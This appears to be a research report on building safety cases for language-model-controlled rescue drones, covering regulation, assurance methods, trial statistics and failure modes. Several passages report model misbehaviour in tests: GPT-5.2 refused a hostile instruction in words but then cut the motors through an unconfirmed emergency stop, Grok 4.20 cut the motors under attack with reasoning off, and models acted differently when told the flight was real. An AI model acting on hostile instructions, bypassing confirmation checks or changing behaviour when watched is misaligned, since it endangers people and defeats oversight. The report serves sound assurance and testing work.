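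The EU AI Act is binding, but it largely leaves aircraft to aviation law. Article 2 exempts an AI system from most of the Act's requirements if the system is high-risk because it is a safety component of a drone covered by the EU's aviation regulation. Article 108 instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for such systems.

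The EU AI Act could apply more directly to the search results. Annex III classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is to dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. That would not cover software that only steers the drone, but it might cover software that tells a ground team which riverbank to search first.

| Rule or standard | Status | Treatment of language models |
|---|---|---|
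| Part 107 (US) | binding | silent |
| Part 108 (US) | not issued as of December 3, 2026 | final text not public at the start of the review |
| Regulation 2019/947 (EU) | binding | silent |
| SORA 2.5 (EU) | in force as an accepted method | silent |
| EASA's AI proposal | draft for consultation, November 2025 | general AI requirements, not specific to drones |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | voluntary, still a draft in 2025 | mostly outside the planned first edition |
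| EU AI Act | binding, with duties phased in | duties for suppliers of general-purpose models, none specific to flight |

### Should emergencies be exempt?

The first argument for exemptions is that authorisation can take too long for an emergency, when a person in a flood may have only hours. Spain's first SAIL III authorisation, for urban deliveries, took nearly a year of work, according to the operator's statement in sUAS News' *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain’s First SAIL III Authorization* (2026).

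The expected benefit of flying an unapproved drone can also exceed the expected harm. Suppose the drone kills an average of one person on the ground per 1,000 flight hours, which is 1,000 times SORA's target rate. A twenty-minute search then has a 1 in 3,000 chance of killing someone. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance of saving someone who would otherwise die, the expected benefit is 30 times the expected harm.

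The argument against skipping the evidence is that both numbers are then unknown. The chance of saving someone depends on whether the drone searches the right bank and notices people there, which nobody has tested. The calculation also omits the harm from false "clear" reports and from collisions with helicopters, whose crews may not have agreed that the risk is worth taking.

If the rescue service tested the drone and its language model before a disaster, the emergency approval would only have to settle the place, the time and the other air traffic, which would remove much of this conflict. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that would fill in a prepared safety argument with the details of each flight, such as the pilot's experience and the current wind.

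If the language model has not been through such tests, a trained pilot can often fly the same drone by hand under the same emergency approval. The lives a drone might save are therefore a strong reason to let it fly, but a much weaker reason to let an untested language model control it. Justifying the model's control would require evidence that it finds people whom a pilot would miss or reach too late.

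## How is the safety case argued, and where is it weak?

A safety case begins with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular job, then breaks that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. For the example flight, the top claim might be that the drone can search the east bank in twenty minutes with an acceptably low risk of injuring anyone, and would probably detect a person lying there.

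The claim needs a *context* that states which aircraft, software version, crew, place and weather it covers, because a drone that is safe in daylight and a light wind may not be safe at dusk in strong gusts. *Sub-claims*, such as "the estimated position is never more than 10 metres wrong", support the top claim. Evidence, such as flight logs that compare the estimate with surveyed points, supports the sub-claims. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in a format called Goal Structuring Notation.

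A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. They propose a standard card for each defeater, recording which claim it affects, who raised it, what could trigger it, what the team did about it and what risk remains. Many of the defeaters they found in the literature amounted to "unless it doesn't work", which gives a reviewer nothing to check.

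The sample card concerns a drone that looks for other aircraft with radar, a camera and a receiver for position broadcasts. The safety case was based on the assumption that combining three sensors made detection more reliable. But if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify shared errors, and glare or cloud could make the system alternate between "avoid" and "ignore". The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing near the sun, but some aircraft cannot use this fix, and the doubt is still marked "open". The card's flight figures are best read as illustrative, because it lists delays of "more than 1.5 seconds" as breaking a two-second limit.

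### One template for many flights

Few rescue services could write a new safety case for every flight. Hunter and colleagues propose a family of cases built from one template. A *feature model* lists the options for the pilot, aircraft, airspace, mission and weather, and the rules for combining them. Their example model has 51 features and 288,202 valid combinations.

The template contains claims with blanks, such as "gusts are below [this drone's limit]". For each flight request, software would fill the blanks with details from the pilot, a weather service and the manufacturer's specifications. If a value is missing, the software would use a cautious default. A fire brigade and a delivery company could therefore use the same argument, but they would have to supply different evidence.

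Hunter and colleagues evaluated the template by working through two example flights. The first was a 16-minute mission with a DJI Mini 4 Pro, whose battery lasts 34 minutes. Gusts reached 6 metres per second, below the drone's limit of 10, and the flight met every condition. The second used a $50 drone in gusts of 8 metres per second. Its manual warns against flying in wind but gives no limit, so the template used a default of 3 metres per second, and the case failed. These examples show that the template can separate a suitable drone from an unsuitable one, but not how often it would make a mistake. The tool for filling in the template automatically was still under construction. Hunter and colleagues also leave open whether a failed case should block the flight or only warn the pilot.

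The template does not require the weather argument for a certified pilot with enough flight hours, on the assumption that such a pilot will make the detailed checks. That is reasonable when the pilot plans the flight, but the certificate is weaker evidence when a language model plans it, because the model makes some of the decisions. A template for the example flight would need extra blanks for the model version, the kinds of instruction tested and the conditions in which the person detector works.

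### Firefighting and mine inspection

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a 2024 research workshop, compares eleven case studies, two of which are similar to disaster work.

One drone uses a depth camera and a thermal camera to look for a fire on the wall of a building, then flies up to it and sprays it. Its engineers described the software and the aircraft in a precise modelling language, then generated a simulation and test cases from that description. They also check whether the drone behaves as the model predicts. This is good evidence that the software follows its design, but weaker evidence that the drone will recognise a fire. Their report lists uncertain perception, sensing that relies on machine learning, and permission to operate as open problems.

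The other drone inspects underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning. Its safety case centres on its ability to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as losing its signal. The engineers listed the hazards, including collisions, fire and explosion, and derived safety requirements from them. They also looked for failures that could disable several parts at once. They tested the drone in a laboratory and in a simulated mine with human figures and other obstacles. According to the report, stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions is still needed. *Making Autonomous Drones Safer Through Situation Coverage based Safety Testing* (Proma, 2025) describes a related project that examines how many of the situations a mine drone might meet are covered by its tests.

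The mine case shows, for the riverbank too, that a narrow claim such as "the drone can get back out" is much easier to support than a claim that the whole mission is safe.

### The York methods

The University of York has published two methods for building these arguments. The first, AMLAS, covers a single machine-learning component, such as a person detector. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

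1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that somebody can measure.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to emergency braking for pedestrians. It reports that each stage has a template argument and that the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

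The second stage requires engineers to write precise requirements. In York's example, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away. This becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary. For a search drone, "notice people on the bank" might become "find at least 90% of people in daylight images taken from 40 metres". Such a rule is harder to write for choosing the right bridge from a spoken description. AMLAS, like the draft aviation standard ARP6983/ED-324, mainly covers models trained in advance on labelled examples.

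York's main emergency-response application is a satellite system that detects wildfires. *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management* (Hawkins, 2023) describes its safety case as the first for a machine-learning component in this field. The case had to specify conditions such as fire size, cloud cover, land type and time of year, and justify the use of historical images as training data. It treats both missed fires and false alarms as dangerous, because a missed fire can spread and a false alarm can send crews somewhere hazardous and leave them unavailable for a real fire. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *ACTIONS demonstrator project final report* covers related work on satellites and wildfires. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes a project that would develop simulations and tests for a drone that searches for victims and provides medical assistance.

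#### Inside and outside the planned conditions

The second method, SACE, covers the whole system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top claim into two parts. The system must be safe in the conditions it was designed for, and it must remain safe if it leaves them. The second part matters a great deal in a disaster, where conditions can change during a single flight.

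The system first has to recognise that it is leaving its planned conditions. Sensors are noisy and slow, so a drone built for winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. It is harder to set a limit for smoke, because haze thickens gradually with no obvious point at which it becomes smoke. The system then needs a *minimum risk strategy*, which could be to return to its planned conditions, land or hand control to a person.

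Having the pilot take over is a poor fallback unless the drone can keep itself safe during the handover. SACE cites evidence that drivers needed about 35 seconds to steady an autonomous car after taking over, and a drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 280 metres in that time.

SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". It also points out that the people who accept a risk are often not the ones exposed to it. On the east bank, those exposed include survivors whom nobody can consult. A rescue service should therefore decide which risks are acceptable, and write down why, before a disaster.

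### A compact case for the east bank

The table sketches a safety case for the example flight. The case assumes daylight, a light wind, a trained pilot with a radio, and a geofence and return time that the team sets before takeoff. Its evidence comes from the systems described in earlier sections.

| Claim | Evidence that exists | What the case assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation: the plan matches what the team leader meant | one translator got 98% of test formulas exactly right | real instructions resemble the test set, and the leader notices a wrong bank or boundary |
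| Position: the estimate stays within 10 metres of the truth | drift measurements, mostly in clear air | drift is no worse beside a broken bridge |
| Map: a pass over ground marked "searched" would find at least 80% of the people there | detector tests on clear and artificially degraded photographs | people on this bank look like those in the photographs |
| Hazard avoidance: the drone stays out of smoke and away from aircraft | proofs that a drone can brake in time, and simulated flights | the smoke map is right, and helicopter crews' radio calls reach the pilot |
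| Fallback: the drone can always end the flight safely | simulated flights and a few real ones | a safe landing place and enough battery remain |
| Supervision: a person catches a bad plan and can stop the flight | reviewing plans raised success from 62% to 94% in simulated missions | the radio works and the person reacts in time |

All six rows have some evidence, but it comes from different drones, models and places, so a team using this argument would have to repeat most of the tests on its own system.

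The position claim fails on its own figures if the drone loses satellite positioning for the whole search. At 1% drift, the error could exceed 10 metres after one kilometre, and the search is 7.2 kilometres long. The team could narrow the claim by limiting the drone to one kilometre of flight without a satellite fix or a recognised landmark, or less if drift is worse in smoke. The team would then have to show that the drone obeys this limit.

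Small doubts about each claim also add up. If each of the six has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be as low as 70%, and would be 95% only if the claims always failed together.

### What 110 clean trials can prove

The geofence has some of the best evidence in the whole case. Ramos Silva and Burke had language models order simulated drones to fly 50 kilometres north, and no drone left the permitted zone in 110 trials. That does not mean the true rate of breaches is zero. If the chance of a breach is *q* per trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *q* that makes this equal to 5%:

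*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/110) ≈ 2.7%

The 95% upper confidence bound on the breach rate is approximately 3/*n*, or about 2.7% for these trials. The trials therefore cannot distinguish a rate of 1% from one in a million.

Even the upper limit of 2.7% is too favorable to the fence, because in 48 trials the model declined the order and the fence had nothing to block. The other 62 trials give an upper limit of 4.7%. Each of the eleven models flew only ten trials, so the upper limit for any one model and the fence together is 26%.

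Showing that the breach rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a breach, or about 47,000 if one breach occurs. At five minutes each, 30,000 simulated trials would take one simulator 104 days, or twenty simulators about five days. The same number of real twenty-minute flights would take 10,000 hours.

These rates are per out-of-range order, and most flights will not include one. If one flight in 100 does, a 2.7% rate means a breach in about one flight in 3,700.

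#### The same order 110 times

The calculation treats the trials as a random sample of the orders a drone will receive in service, but all 110 trials used the same order. A program that compares the same distant point with the same boundary should give the same answer every time, so the 62 blocked orders are closer to one repeated test than to 62 different tests.

Harder tests would include a target one metre outside the fence and a route that starts and ends inside but cuts across a corner. A few hundred varied tests like these would be better evidence than 30,000 repeats of the original order. Engineers could also prove mathematically that the fence program is correct for every possible target. Nobody can do that for a language model, so test statistics matter more for claims that depend on the model.

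### When one error defeats several safeguards

Safety arguments often rely on several layers of protection. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 1% of flights. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one flight in a million. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from the same position error, all three fail together in about one flight in 1,000.

The geofence, the search map and the return home can all depend on a single position estimate. Drift in that estimate can put a drone outside its fence, leave a gap in the search map or make the drone land away from its launch point. One error can cause all three on the same flight without triggering an alarm, because every calculation uses the same wrong position. Smoke avoidance is less affected if the drone maps the smoke with its own camera, since the smoke and the drone are then misplaced by the same amount. If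 the smoke boundary comes from another source, the full error applies.

Ramos Silva and Burke found similar faults in the altitude readings of both real quadcopters they flew outdoors. The autopilot, the server's safety checks and the language model all failed to detect them. The server uses the autopilot's position estimate and never reads the sensors directly, so it can work with or without satellite positioning but cannot detect an error in the estimate.

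Adding sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) designed a software copilot for air taxis that detects false GPS positions among tall buildings. It compares GPS with lidar and inertial sensors, which they assumed were reliable. Smoke can block lidar, so a drone near a fire could lose its check on GPS when its GPS position is false.

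The researchers proved, among other requirements, that the aircraft keeps using a sensor if the pilot disagrees that it is faulty. This keeps the pilot in charge, but if the pilot wrongly rejects the warning, the aircraft follows a false position and the proof still holds. The proof also assumes that the pilot answers every warning. They left late and missing answers to future work.

Engineers following SACE should look for common causes of failure at every level of the design. For the example drone, a camera that recognises a marker on the levee would give a partly independent check on position, and a downward-facing laser would do the same for height. A timer can trigger the drone's return without position data, although the drone still needs its position to find its way home.

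### From the simulator to the river

Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of trials, and the safest way to test dangerous ones. SACE requires engineers to justify why a simulator is realistic enough to support the claims they base on it. This can be difficult even for well-specified tasks. In another case study from *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a robot arm had to grasp space debris. Some of its 20 requirements appeared to be met in simulation, but tests on the physical robot revealed gaps.

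Another problem is that a language model's behaviour can depend on whether its instructions describe the flight as real. In the simulated trials, Ramos Silva and Burke included a paragraph telling the models that the aircraft was a simulator. For the real flights they changed that one paragraph, and the model added a health check before takeoff that it had previously left out. This was an improvement, but it means that simulated trials do not show exactly what the model will do with a real aircraft.

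Their real flights also took place in conditions very different from those on a riverbank. The drone that flew without satellite positioning did so in an indoor cage about 3 metres across, so the flights provide no evidence about drift over hundreds of metres.

#### Tests written by the builders

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote the 29 hostile test cases for their own server. They acknowledge the limits of this, and describe the result as covering "every case we could think to pose". They recommend that someone who did not build the server write a new set of tests, and that outside specialists try to break into the system. They expect neither to be expensive.

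The server required confirmation before a model could cut the motors, but the emergency-stop function could also cut them without confirmation. The researchers discovered this gap when, in one of their own trials, GPT-5.2 refused a hostile instruction in words and then used the emergency stop. They have since closed the gap, but an outsider looking for every way to stop the motors might have found it sooner.

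A safety case, like a test suite, can leave out the most serious problems. Gohar and colleagues warn of *defeater hacking*, in which a team records minor doubts that it can easily answer and omits the serious ones. For the east bank, a case that discussed wind and battery life at length could look thorough without mentioning one of the main ways the search could fail, which is that the drone might miss a person covered in mud.

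### When the model changes

A safety case applies to a particular version of a system, but suppliers can revise or withdraw a language model at any time. One of the eleven models in Ramos Silva and Burke's main test was a preview that replaced a model the supplier withdrew during the study. They recommend testing at least one model that runs on the researchers' own computer, so that others can repeat the tests later.

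Changing a model's settings can matter as much as changing its version. In the mission with hostile instructions, Grok 4.20 cut the simulated drone's motors in all ten trials with reasoning switched off and in none of ten with reasoning switched on. This is only one model and one attack, but a safety case based on trials with reasoning on would no longer hold if somebody switched it off to save time. Some services that route requests to models also choose which company runs the model and at what numerical precision, so a team could unknowingly use a different configuration from the one it tested.

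A model stored on the team's own computer changes only when the team changes it, and it works without the internet, which is useful in a flood. But the small models that Ramos Silva and Burke ran on a laptop were much less capable. The two that completed the tests managed a basic flight and stayed inside the geofence, but failed all six multi-step missions. Each model was tested only once on each mission. Larger models need more powerful computers.

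Updating the language model invalidates only some of the safety evidence. A proof that the geofence program is correct still holds if that program is unchanged. The team does have to repeat tests of how the model interprets instructions and how well supervisors catch its mistakes, because a new model may make different ones. If the new model interprets about 300 varied instructions without an error, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misreads fewer than 1% of instructions of that kind. They could run this test overnight without flying a drone.

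The York methods provide only part of the answer, because SACE covers the work before a system enters service and leaves operation and maintenance to other guidance. Hawkins described keeping the wildfire case valid throughout the system's life as ongoing research. Gohar and colleagues' cards can at least record a software update as a trigger for review, so that somebody knows which claims to recheck.

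### Can simple limits replace assurance of the model?

A rescue service may not need to show that its language model is safe if simpler software limits what the model can do. The geofence, altitude limit, speed limit and battery rule are short programs that engineers can test thoroughly, and they work the same way whichever model sends the commands. AMLAS supports this approach by allowing weaker requirements for a machine-learning component when conventional parts of the system provide a backup.

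This argument is strong for the harms that the limits cover, such as flying into a town or climbing into a helicopter's airspace. But it depends on the drone's position data being correct and on somebody setting the limits correctly. "Stay out of the smoke" becomes a hard limit only after somebody draws the smoke's boundary. If the language model draws it, the limit is only as reliable as the model. The pilot should therefore draw or confirm the boundary, and check it again as the smoke moves.

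The limits do not cover several other harms. The drone can fall on a survivor inside the geofence or land on one at a permitted speed. It can search the wrong bank if the fence includes both, or report the correct bank clear when someone is still there. Hawkins's wildfire case treats this kind of wrong report as a safety problem, even though a satellite cannot hit anyone, and a search drone's safety case should do the same.

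The claim about "clear" reports is also much easier to test than a very low accident rate. If a drone finds 14 out of 14 volunteers placed along the bank, the team can be 95% confident that it finds at least 80% of people in those conditions (0.8^14 ≈ 0.04). If it misses one, it has to find 21 out of 22 to give the same confidence. The volunteers would need to lie still, wear muddy clothes and be in places that the drone's developers did not choose. Separate tests for smoke, dusk and tree cover would bring the total to a few dozen passes if the drone does well.
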